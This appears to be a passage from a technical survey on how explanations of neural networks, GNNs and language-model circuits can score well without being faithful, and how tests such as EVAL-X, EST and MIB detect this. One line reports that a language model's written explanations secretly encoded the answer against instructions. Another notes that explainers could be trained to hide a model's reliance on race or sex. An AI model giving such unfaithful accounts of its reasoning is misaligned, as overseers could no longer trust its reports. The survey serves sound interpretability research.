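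The same could happen in an explainer, such as the GAT version of Graph Circuit Learning that did better in cross-validation with all possible connections than with the transformer's real pathways. Its attention could show which components were useful for it to compare, even if the transformer doesn't connect them. To test this, researchers could choose pairs of links with high attention between them in the explainer, and equally distant pairs with low attention. For each pair, they would patch each link alone and then both together in the transformer. If the interactions were no larger in the high-attention pairs, the attention would be informative only about the explainer.

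## How can a trained explainer score well without being faithful?

A trained explainer learns to raise a score, and it can often do so without describing the target network. The best-studied way is encoding, where the answer can be read from which parts of the input the explainer selects, instead of from the content of those parts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the training objective of two popular explainers, L2X and INVASE, rewards encoding.

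### L2X, INVASE and the hidden code

L2X and INVASE each consist of two networks. The selector looks at the whole input and picks a few features, such as pixels. The predictor receives only those features, with the rest blanked out, and has to give the answer. The two networks train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x_M) - \lambda\,|M|\big].$$

Here $M$ is the set of features the selector picks, $x_M$ is the input with only those features visible, and $y$ is the answer. The objective penalizes each visible feature by $\lambda$. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance.

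The predictor is meant to succeed only if the visible features contain the relevant information, but the choice of which features are visible can also reveal the answer.

Suppose an input has four features, each set by a coin flip, and the answer is yes when the third and fourth match. The selector, which sees all four, reveals only the first feature when the answer is yes and only the second when it is no. A predictor trained with this selector can learn to tell the answer from which feature is revealed and score 100%, even though the values of those two features have nothing to do with the answer.

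The code even scores higher under the shared objective than revealing the third and fourth features, which also allows perfect predictions. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the code reveals one feature and scores log 1 − 0.1, or −0.1. The other option reveals two features and scores −0.2.

If the predictor is instead trained on random subsets of the features, the first feature is visible equally often for both answers, so the predictor scores only 50% on the selector's choices. The code's objective then falls to log 0.5 − 0.1, or −0.79, while revealing the third and fourth features still scores −0.2.

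Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature per case. It can also signal a class by selecting no features. In the example, revealing nothing when the answer is no would halve the average penalty.

The choice of features can also encode uncertainty. Twenty features allow more than a million different selections, and the predictor can learn a separate set of class probabilities for each.

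Joint training can also hide a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, which indicates heart damage, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to reveal, and reveal nothing else. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it receives, so the explanation never includes the blood test.

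### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X tests for encoding by training a separate predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features. Each feature is equally likely to be kept or hidden, regardless of the input. The choice of features therefore carries no information about the answer, so the predictor has to learn from their values. This predictor then scores the explainer's selections.

ROAR, an older test, also trains a new predictor, but on the explainer's own selections. This predictor can learn the explainer's code, so an encoding explainer can score well on ROAR.

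REAL-X applies the same remedy during training. Its predictor learns from random subsets of the features, and its selector learns to pick a few features that let this predictor predict accurately. Jethani and colleagues also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

They tested all four explainers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each explainer, they chose the setting that revealed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network that used the whole image.

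| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X revealed a single pixel per image, and EVAL-X's accuracy with that pixel was little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X used the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X, so its result suggests that joint training caused much of the problem. However, the rule for choosing settings favoured tiny selections, so the table shows results under strong pressure to select few pixels. L2X might encode less if it had to reveal more pixels.

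Jethani and colleagues also used three artificial datasets in which one feature determines which of two formulas gives the answer. REAL-X selected this feature every time, INVASE in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%. On all three datasets, INVASE had a higher AUROC than REAL-X when each used its own predictor, but a lower one when both were evaluated with EVAL-X. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

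The last test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

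As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human opinion can't establish that an explanation is faithful to a model. But radiologists can judge whether a region of an X-ray contains evidence of an enlarged heart, and their ranking supports REAL-X on that narrower question.

### What the remedy assumes

EVAL-X works only if its predictor learns to handle every selection that an explainer might make. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random selection contains 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The predictor almost never trains on images with only one visible pixel, so its score for L2X depends on extrapolation. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for individual subsets and found that it performed similarly. The conclusion about L2X is safe anyway, because one pixel can't identify a digit with 96% accuracy.

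EVAL-X also gives REAL-X an advantage, since the predictor that guides REAL-X's selector has the same training goal as the evaluator. If the predictor and the evaluator make the same mistake on small selections, REAL-X can exploit it without lowering its score. The radiologists' ranking and the artificial datasets are useful partly because they don't depend on EVAL-X.

The remedy also doesn't settle whether the explanation describes the data or the target network. In these experiments, $y$ was the correct label, so a good selection shows where the data contain information about the label. To explain a target network, researchers would use the network's output as $y$. Even then, if every fire engine is red and has a ladder, as in the earlier example, a selector could get a perfect EVAL-X score by revealing only the ladder, even though the target uses only colour.

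### A definition of encoding

Researchers had recognised encoding in examples before they had a general definition of it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it through conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected gives extra information about the answer, even after taking the values of those features into account. In symbols, for some selection $M$ with values $a$,

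$$P(y \mid x_M = a,\ \text{the selector picks } M) \neq P(y \mid x_M = a).$$

In the coin-flip example, suppose the selector reveals the first feature and it is heads. The probability of yes is 0.5 given only that this feature is heads, but 1 given also that the selector revealed it. If the selector always reveals the third and fourth features, the two probabilities are equal, so that explanation does not encode.

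Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X has a weakness by this definition. A summary of the work, *Demystifying Encoding*, calls EVAL-X a weak detector. It gives the best possible score only to explanations that don't encode, but it can still score an encoding explanation above some non-encoding ones, which a strong detector never does.

For instance, a selector might reveal the third and fourth features when the answer is yes, and only the first when it is no. This selector encodes the answer, because the first feature appears alone only when the answer is no. EVAL-X would still score it at 75%, since EVAL-X's predictor gets every yes case right and guesses on the rest. It would give a lower score, 50%, to a selector that always reveals the first feature, even though that selector doesn't encode the answer.

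Puli and colleagues propose a strong detector, STRIPE-X, which would have to rank the second selector at least as high as the first. An explanation can therefore rank high with such a detector without being informative.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* also applied STRIPE-X to explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. The paper's final version reports that these explanations encoded the answer even though the prompt asked for explanations that did not.

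Explainers without a trained selector can also encode, meaning that their masks carry information through the inputs they blank out. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) examined methods that score each input's importance, including integrated gradients, on artificial logic tasks. Some rarely encoded on simple tasks, but the masks consistently did when the top-level rule was an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

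### Graph networks that explain themselves

A self-explainable GNN also has two parts that train together: an extractor that highlights part of the graph, and a classifier that uses that part to predict the label. Researchers hoped that this design would guarantee faithfulness, since the classifier can use only what the extractor passes on. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations both in several such networks and in the measures used to check them. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that models designed to be interpretable often have only one interpretable part and are otherwise black boxes, so their explanations need checking like any others.

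*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly the design can fail. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier learns which answer each highlighted colour stands for and gets every answer right.

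Both highlighted nodes appear in every graph, so they can't be the reason for the prediction. Swapping their roles would reverse every explanation without changing any prediction. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate and prove that, for five existing designs, a network that produces them can reach the lowest possible expected loss.

The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will lead to this solution, so researchers tested three designs on four datasets. They first deliberately trained each network to highlight irrelevant nodes that they had chosen, such as background pixels or punctuation marks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the highlighted nodes matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%, and accuracy stayed close to normal or improved. A dishonest developer could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on race or sex.

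With its usual training, one of the designs, DIR, failed to find useful parts of the digit in graphs made from handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 41.8%. When the researchers trained it to highlight the background instead, its accuracy rose to 94.7%. A code can apparently be easier to learn than a good explanation, so training may produce a code instead.

Degenerate explanations also appeared when no one had planted them. On the digit graphs, a design called SMGNN was 86.8% accurate but highlighted mostly background. Its AUROC for finding the digit's own pixels was 0.43, worse than chance. Another design, GSAT, reached 94.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.83 on the same data, so the problem isn't inevitable. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned these networks to give small explanations, so the results may not represent networks with looser limits on explanation size.

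### Catching a degenerate explanation

Fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes after removing or isolating the highlighted parts, can miss this failure. Suppose a graph has five red nodes, three blue ones and a green one, and the extractor highlights the green node whenever blue nodes don't outnumber red ones. If a test deletes everything except the green node, blue still doesn't outnumber red, so the extractor highlights the green node again and the answer stays the same. Deleting only the green node could change the classifier's output, which would make the node look essential.

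Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which tries many graphs between the explanation $R$ and the full graph $G$ and records the largest change in output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the whole self-explainable GNN, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, one of these graphs would keep the green and violet nodes, all three blue nodes and two of the red ones. The answer would change even though the green node was still there, so the explanation would fail the test.

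EST rejected 48% to 49% of the planted explanations for the red and blue graphs. A test that replaced the rest of the graph with that of another graph rejected at most 3%, and one that deleted links at random rejected at most 11%. EST tried only 50 altered graphs per case, and its rejection rate rose to about 65% with more attempts. On the digit graphs, EST rejected all the planted explanations.

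EST can also reject a faithful explanation if an altered graph is too unlike the training data. It doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant parts alongside the relevant ones. On a set of film reviews, GSAT passed perfectly by highlighting the entire graph.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) shows that requiring an explanation to be small can make it less faithful. For example, in a task where the correct answer is yes if a graph contains any red node, highlighting one of ten red nodes is enough to justify the answer, but deleting that node doesn't change the answer because nine remain. The paper proves that on some tasks, the smallest sufficient explanations have zero faithfulness under a measure that covers both whether the explanation is enough to produce the answer and whether changing it changes the answer. However, explanations that include every cause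 can be prohibitively large and computationally intractable to find.

Different measures can therefore favour different explanations. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* that existing faithfulness measures are not interchangeable.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A similar incentive can arise with transcoders, which CodeCircuit uses to build attribution graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) explains that each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This can make a graph simpler, but it can also reward the transcoder for using a shortcut that the model doesn't take.

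Suppose the MLP block in layer 1 reads a value $x$ of 3 and writes $h = x$. The block in layer 2 reads only $h$ and writes $2h$, or 6. A transcoder that represents each block separately needs two active features. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that reads $x$ and writes 3 to the first block's output and 6 to the second's. It reproduces both outputs exactly with half as many active features, so it scores better on a training objective that penalises active features.

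The resulting graph misrepresents how the model reaches 6 because it leaves out layer 2's dependence on layer 1. If we set $h$ to 0 inside the model, layer 2 outputs 0, but the cross-layer feature still receives $x = 3$ and predicts 6. If $x$ and $h$ always change together in ordinary text, we can't detect the mistake by measuring reconstruction accuracy on that text.

A single feature can be a fair summary of several blocks that merely strengthen the same piece of information, if the user only wants to know what information affects the output. It is also easier to read than a graph listing every repetition. But it is not enough for a user who wants to know the route the information takes. The example shows only that the incentive exists, and researchers would need to patch intermediate signals in real models to find out how often it produces a wrong circuit.

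In a slightly different test, Friedman and Song edited facts in Gemma-2-2B, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the attribution graph changed. They then added the features associated with the new fact to the unedited model. The top 5% shifted the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features ranked by their influence in the whole graph.

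This is good evidence that the selected features affect the answer. But the procedure adds a feature's contributions directly to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. In the example above, removing the shortcut feature this way would subtract 3 from layer 1's output and 6 from layer 2's, as the transcoder predicts. The feature would pass the test even though the model computes the 6 from layer 1's output.

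### Three failures and the tests that expose them

A trained explainer can get an undeservedly high score in three ways. It can use encoding, exploit correlations that the target doesn't use, or fit the evaluation score itself.

| Failure | Designs most exposed | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the answer | Selectors trained jointly with a predictor, such as L2X, INVASE and self-explainable GNNs | Score the selections with a predictor trained on random subsets, or use STRIPE-X or EST |
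| Exploiting correlations the target does not use | Surrogates, error detectors, and explainers trained on labelled circuits | Change the correlated features separately in the target and compare its response with the explainer's prediction |
| Fitting the evaluation score | Explainers trained or selected on the same score that later ranks them | Compare with shuffled explanations and with rules that ignore the explanation or the target |

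Mask learners such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are partly protected against encoding because the target's parameters stay fixed, so the target can't learn an arbitrary code. But the mask can still exploit the target's existing behaviour. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' star graphs, for instance, an empty mask could reveal that the answer was no. This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, even though the target never trained on such masks. MotifExplainer can have the same problem because its attention weights depend on an embedding of the whole graph, which already contains the information behind the target's answer.

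Surrogates such as VRX and DnX are more likely to exploit correlations, since any feature that predicts the target's outputs can help them match those outputs. CHARM can likewise exploit features that predict errors, which is why control tasks are worth running. Graph Circuit Learning can apply patterns from its training circuits to a transformer that works differently, although it has no predictor to receive a code.

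*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a common way to score written descriptions of a language model's features and shows that the score can hardly depend on the description. A second language model receives the description and some text with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A rule that ignored the description and answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on yes and no cases) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as scorers.

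The researchers then used passages without this positional clue and had a scorer predict the feature's activity. The correlation with the actual activity was 0.331 with the correct description, 0.013 with a shuffled one and 0.015 with the best rule based on position. The descriptions therefore contained useful information, but the original test measured it poorly.

Shuffling doesn't expose encoding, though. If we swapped the selections between yes and no cases in the coin-flip example, the jointly trained predictor's accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. This drop would make the explanation look highly informative, and in a sense it is, because the selections encode the answer.

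A score that is too lenient can also hide damage. After Friedman and Song edited a fact, the transcoder's replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but its completeness score fell by only about 0.06. They interpret the gap as error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer represent. Anyone who chose a transcoder by completeness alone could easily miss the damage.

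### Why a more expressive explainer can be worse

An explainer can encode an answer only if it has access to the answer or can compute it. In the red and blue graphs, an extractor that scored each node from its colour alone would give the green node the same score every time. An extractor has to combine information from the whole graph to use the green and violet nodes as a code. A graph network with more rounds of message passing, or with attention between all nodes, can do this more easily.

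Even a small explainer can score well without being faithful if its inputs already contain the answer, as PGExplainer's can. GraphMask restricts the explainer's inputs more, but node states in later layers may also contain much of the answer, so the explainer could still encode it in the mask.

More flexible explainers can also fit more of the accidental patterns in their training cases, and graph attention can learn to focus on nodes that reveal the kind of case. But message passing helped Graph Circuit Learning choose correct links. Researchers could test what message passing adds by training selectors with and without it, then scoring each selector with both its own jointly trained predictor and EVAL-X. If message passing improved only the scores from the jointly trained predictors, it would probably be helping the selector encode the answer.

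## What do tests that remove or replace parts measure?

When nobody knows the correct explanation, researchers usually test an explainer by altering the input and measuring how the target network's output changes. The result is called a fidelity score, and many comparisons between explainers rely on it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $G$ be a graph, $R$ the part that the explainer selected, and $\hat y$ the class that the target predicted. The two basic scores are

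$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid G \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid R).$$

Suppose a GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 for a whole molecule, 0.30 without the links that an explanation selects, and 0.85 with only those links. The removal score, Fid₊, is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the isolation score, Fid₋, is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A high removal score suggests that the links were necessary for the prediction, and a low isolation score suggests that they were sufficient. If either of two chemical groups is enough for the prediction, an explanation that selects only one of them passes the isolation test but fails the removal test, because the other group still supports the prediction.

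Both scores also depend on the size of the explanation. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explainer can get the best possible scores by selecting the whole graph. To account for size, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares only explanations that leave out the same share of the graph's links.

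Comparing explainers with random importance scores also helps. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) did this for several explainers at two fixed sizes. Most did better than random, but DeepLift did worse on two artificial datasets. The survey attributes this to DeepLift ignoring the structure of the graph.

### Unnatural inputs

The main objection to these scores is that a reduced input may be unlike anything the target was trained on. Zheng and colleagues give the example of mutagenic molecules, where the accepted explanation is often an NO₂ group with only two links. A GNN trained on whole molecules had no two-link fragments in its training data, so it may misclassify the fragment even if NO₂ was the reason for its original prediction. The correct explanation would then get a poor isolation score. A high removal score is ambiguous for the same reason, since the output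 may have fallen because the links mattered or because the remaining graph was unlike the training data.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) checks whether the unfamiliar shape of the altered graphs lowers accuracy, using data with known explanations. It removes the uninformative links first. If accuracy falls while all the informative links are still in place, the unfamiliar shape is the likely cause.

Dasgupta and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing real inputs that share an explanation, without removing anything, to measure consistency and sufficiency. But they show that nobody can verify an explainer this way if it gives almost every input its own explanation, as often happens when the explanations are masks over the links of a large graph.

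### Retraining or fine-tuning the target

In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, researchers remove the features that an explainer ranks highest from both the training and the test images. They then train a new network on the altered training images, so that the altered test images resemble those it was trained on, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features held information about the label that the rest of the image did not. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular explanation methods ranked features no better than chance.

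ROAR assumes that the new network depends on the same evidence as the original. In the earlier fire engine example, the target uses only colour, but every fire engine also has a ladder. An explainer that correctly selects colour would do badly on ROAR, because the new network could learn to use ladders and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label, which may differ from what the target uses. (As mentioned earlier, the new network can also learn an explainer's code.)

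*GInX-Eval* adapts the idea to GNNs by fine-tuning the target GNN at each level of removal instead of training a new one from scratch. On MUTAG, removing 90% of the links, starting with those in the accepted explanation, lowered performance by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. Fine-tuning may have corrected for the unfamiliar graphs, or it may have taught the GNN to use other evidence, and we can't tell which from these two figures. The GNN's accuracy was also still 85% after a random change to half the links, which makes it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones by how much accuracy falls.

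Both tests change the network that the explanation is supposed to describe. Zheng and colleagues add that this network is often a black box that outsiders can't retrain.

### Removing a few links at a time

Zheng and colleagues do not change the target and make smaller changes to the graph. For the removal score, they delete each explained link with a probability of 0.1. For the isolation score, they keep all the explained links and keep each of the others with a probability of 0.9. They repeat this 50 times and average the results. In a molecule with 30 links, five of them explained, the removal test deletes 0.5 links on average, and the isolation test keeps an average of 27.5. These graphs are much closer to the training data than a five-link fragment.

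The test of the new scores damages known explanations by deleting correct links and adding wrong ones. A good removal score should fall as the damage increases, so its rank correlation with the amount of damage should be close to −1. The table compares the usual removal score with the version that uses partial removal.

| Dataset | GCN, full removal | GCN, partial removal | GIN, full removal | GIN, partial removal |
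|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Partial removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while the usual score was close to useless in several. In the remaining case, both scores ranked the explanations exactly backwards. That case used the Tree-Grid dataset and GIN, a GNN that adds up its messages without weighting them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. If so, it may not rely on the planted pattern, and the score could correctly reflect what the network uses even though the planted pattern is the wrong reference for judging it. The experiment assumes that each target uses the pattern that people consider correct.

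Partial removal also relies on small changes being informative, which makes redundant links harder to detect. Suppose an explanation contains two links, and the output falls by 0.8 only if both are missing. Full removal gives a score of 0.8. If each link is instead removed with a probability of 0.1, both disappear in 1% of the samples, so the average score is 0.008. At the extreme, a test that changes nothing has no unnatural inputs but gives every explanation a score of zero. Partial removal doesn't solve the problem of size either, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

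Fang and colleagues' OAR, from the same year, measures an explanation's adversarial robustness by holding the explained part of the graph fixed and testing how much altering the rest can change the prediction. If the explained part is sufficient, the prediction should stay the same. OAR gives less weight to altered graphs that look unlike the data. This requires a second model to estimate how typical each graph is, and that model's mistakes affect the score.

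The Extension Sufficiency Test detected far more of the planted explanations in the red and blue graphs than random deletion did, which gives some independent support for searching for damaging changes. Zheng and colleagues object to adversarial methods in general because the results can depend on random starting values.

### Deleting a link or silencing its message

"Removing a link" in a GNN can mean two things, which Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*. Deleting the link makes the network recalculate its weights for the remaining links, while silencing it sets its message to zero but leaves the other weights unchanged.

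The first GAT example in this reference shows that the choice between silencing and deleting a neighbour can change the sign of the removal score. Three neighbours have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and messages of 1, 2 and 3, so the node's new state is 1.42. If we silence the first neighbour, the state falls to 0.76. If we delete it, the other weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the state rises to 2.27. The removal score for this link is therefore 0.67 with silencing and −0.84 with deletion.

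Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always agree in a network where adding a zero message changes nothing and the weight of each link doesn't depend on which other links exist. GIN meets both conditions. A GCN fails the second because its weights depend on how many links each node has, and a GAT fails it because of the softmax. A network that averages its messages fails the first because a zero message still counts towards the average.

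They then tested whether the choice between deletion and silencing can change which explanation scores higher. For each trained GNN, they used integrated gradients to rank the links twice, once based on deletion and once on silencing. They removed the top 10% to 50% of links in each ranking, using both deletion and silencing, and measured the total fall in the target's output for the predicted class.

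In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that could be assessed, each ranking scored higher on the test that matched how the ranking was built. In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the two tests differed by less than 0.00001, as the proof predicts. Only three of the 11 combinations used graph attention (GATv2), all on molecules, so the evidence about attention is narrow.

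This matters for mask learners too, because training them also involves choosing an operation. A common implementation of GNNExplainer scales messages after the network has calculated its weights, so it learns from partly silenced links. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored its rankings with both operations, the results differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. But when they trained a second version using deletion, each version beat the other on the test that matched its training in only four combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, so these results are less reliable than those for integrated gradients.

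Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the GNN would predict if a bond were absent, while silencing suits questions about the network's calculation. However, silencing can leave a GAT with active weights that add up to less than 1, which never happens in ordinary use.

### Scoring a circuit

The same kind of test works inside a language model. Researchers keep a proposed circuit intact, patch everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardises this test across four tasks: working out who receives an object in a sentence, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

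Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement signals, because changing the counterfactual changes the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to score the correct name above a random one.

The benchmark measures $m$, how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the counterfactual one. With $N$ as the full model, $\varnothing$ as the model with every component patched and $C$ as the circuit, faithfulness is

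$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the preference is 4 in the full model, −1 with everything patched and 3 in the circuit, $f$ is 4/5, or 0.8. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model's parts, then summarise the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

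where $k$ is the share of parts in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that produce the correct answer strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 1.4 for half the range of sizes and 0.6 for the other half, CPR is 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4.

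The MAttr score of 5.6 discussed earlier is a CPR, and it implies a CMD of at least about 4.6. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. Published results are hard to compare because some report CPR and others report CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reports CMD for Llama 3.1.

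*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the correct answer. Suppose three components add 2, 2 and −3 to the model's preference, for a total of 1, and the fully patched model has a preference of 0. A method that correctly picks the strongest component first gets an $f$ of −3, which is 4 away from the full model's value of 1. A method that picks one of the weaker components gets an $f$ of 2, which is only 1 away. The −3 component is a poor model of the behaviour on its own, so its bad score is correct in that sense, but CMD is a poor measure of whether a method can find the components with the largest effects.

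Both summaries also have the bias towards large circuits that Arora and colleagues pointed out, because sizes from 20% to 100% of the model make up 80% of the range of sizes.

Using these measures, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and mask learning did best at finding circuits. They also included a model trained to use a known circuit, for which they could report AUROC instead.

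### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

An ablation is any intervention meant to delete a signal, and patching is one example. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define one:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to alter whole components, single links or complete paths
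- what to put in place of the original signal
- whether to alter every token position or only some
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related parts of language models, and no two had made the same six choices about ablation, the removal or replacement of parts. The best-known circuit, which GPT-2 uses to complete sentences with the right person's name, was defined by the links between components but tested by altering whole components. They retested this circuit and two others, and found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation often led to significantly different faithfulness scores.

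The result of such a test can depend on the replacement value. Suppose an attention head outputs 5 on every prompt in a dataset, and a later block works only if it receives at least 3. Replacing the head's output with zero shuts down the later block, so the head looks essential. Replacing the output with its average over the dataset, or with its value on another prompt, leaves it at 5, so the head looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because replacing the output with zero tests whether the model needs the signal at all, while the other replacements test whether it needs the part of the signal that varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues prefer these other replacements because they keep the model closer to its normal activity and isolate a narrow task from general abilities such as grammar.

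The result also depends on the direction of the test. One test runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, so information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Another runs the corrupted prompt and restores the clean signals inside the circuit. Those signals can then travel through links outside the circuit, so a circuit with missing links could still pass. Both tests compare the final output with the full model's, and a paper could report either result as faithfulness.

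Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. If researchers trained Graph Circuit Learning on circuits found by ablation, its labels would therefore depend on that method too.

### When criteria disagree

The choice between tests would matter less if they all preferred the same explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that they need not. They describe a faithfulness criterion by three components:

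- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs to be tested
- the assessment, which sets what counts as a good response from the target
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number

For example, a test called comprehensiveness is the removal score for text. It removes all the highlighted words at once and measures how much the output falls. AOPC, a related test for images, measures the fall after removing the most important region, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and averages the results.

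Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria in this way. Two test whether the importance values match the observed changes in output. Three test whether disturbing the important features changes the output. The other three test whether the important features are enough to support the output by themselves, or whether disturbing the remaining features leaves the output unchanged. ROAR falls outside the framework because it changes the target, and circuit tests would too because they intervene inside the model.

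The paper proves with a constructed example that three of the eight criteria can reverse one another's rankings of explanations, but it doesn't measure how often the eight disagree in practice. In the example, the target's score is 20 when all four input features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. One of the three criteria, infidelity, is the average squared error of an explanation's predictions about these four changes. The other two use only the explanation's top two features.

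| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only these remain (lower is better) | Score lost when these are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20. The target isn't especially odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that disagreement is possible, but real explainers could still agree most of the time.

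Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons for such disagreement: people might have different concepts of faithfulness, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a concept that is not fully specified. They favour the last. All eight criteria require an explanation to be accurate about the target, but highlighting a set of features doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it, and those claims need different tests.

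This account fits the example well, because all three criteria are calculated exactly and still disagree. It fits the problem of unnatural inputs less well, because two researchers who both want to know whether a set of links was sufficient can get different results if one of them tests on unnatural fragments. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that some choices, such as the replacement value, may be matters of measurement.

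They advise justifying a criterion by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when refusing credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among the applicant's characteristics.

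Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the threshold for approval, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short. The bank's researchers allow this, but their example uses a much stronger profile, set at the 75th percentile of each characteristic.

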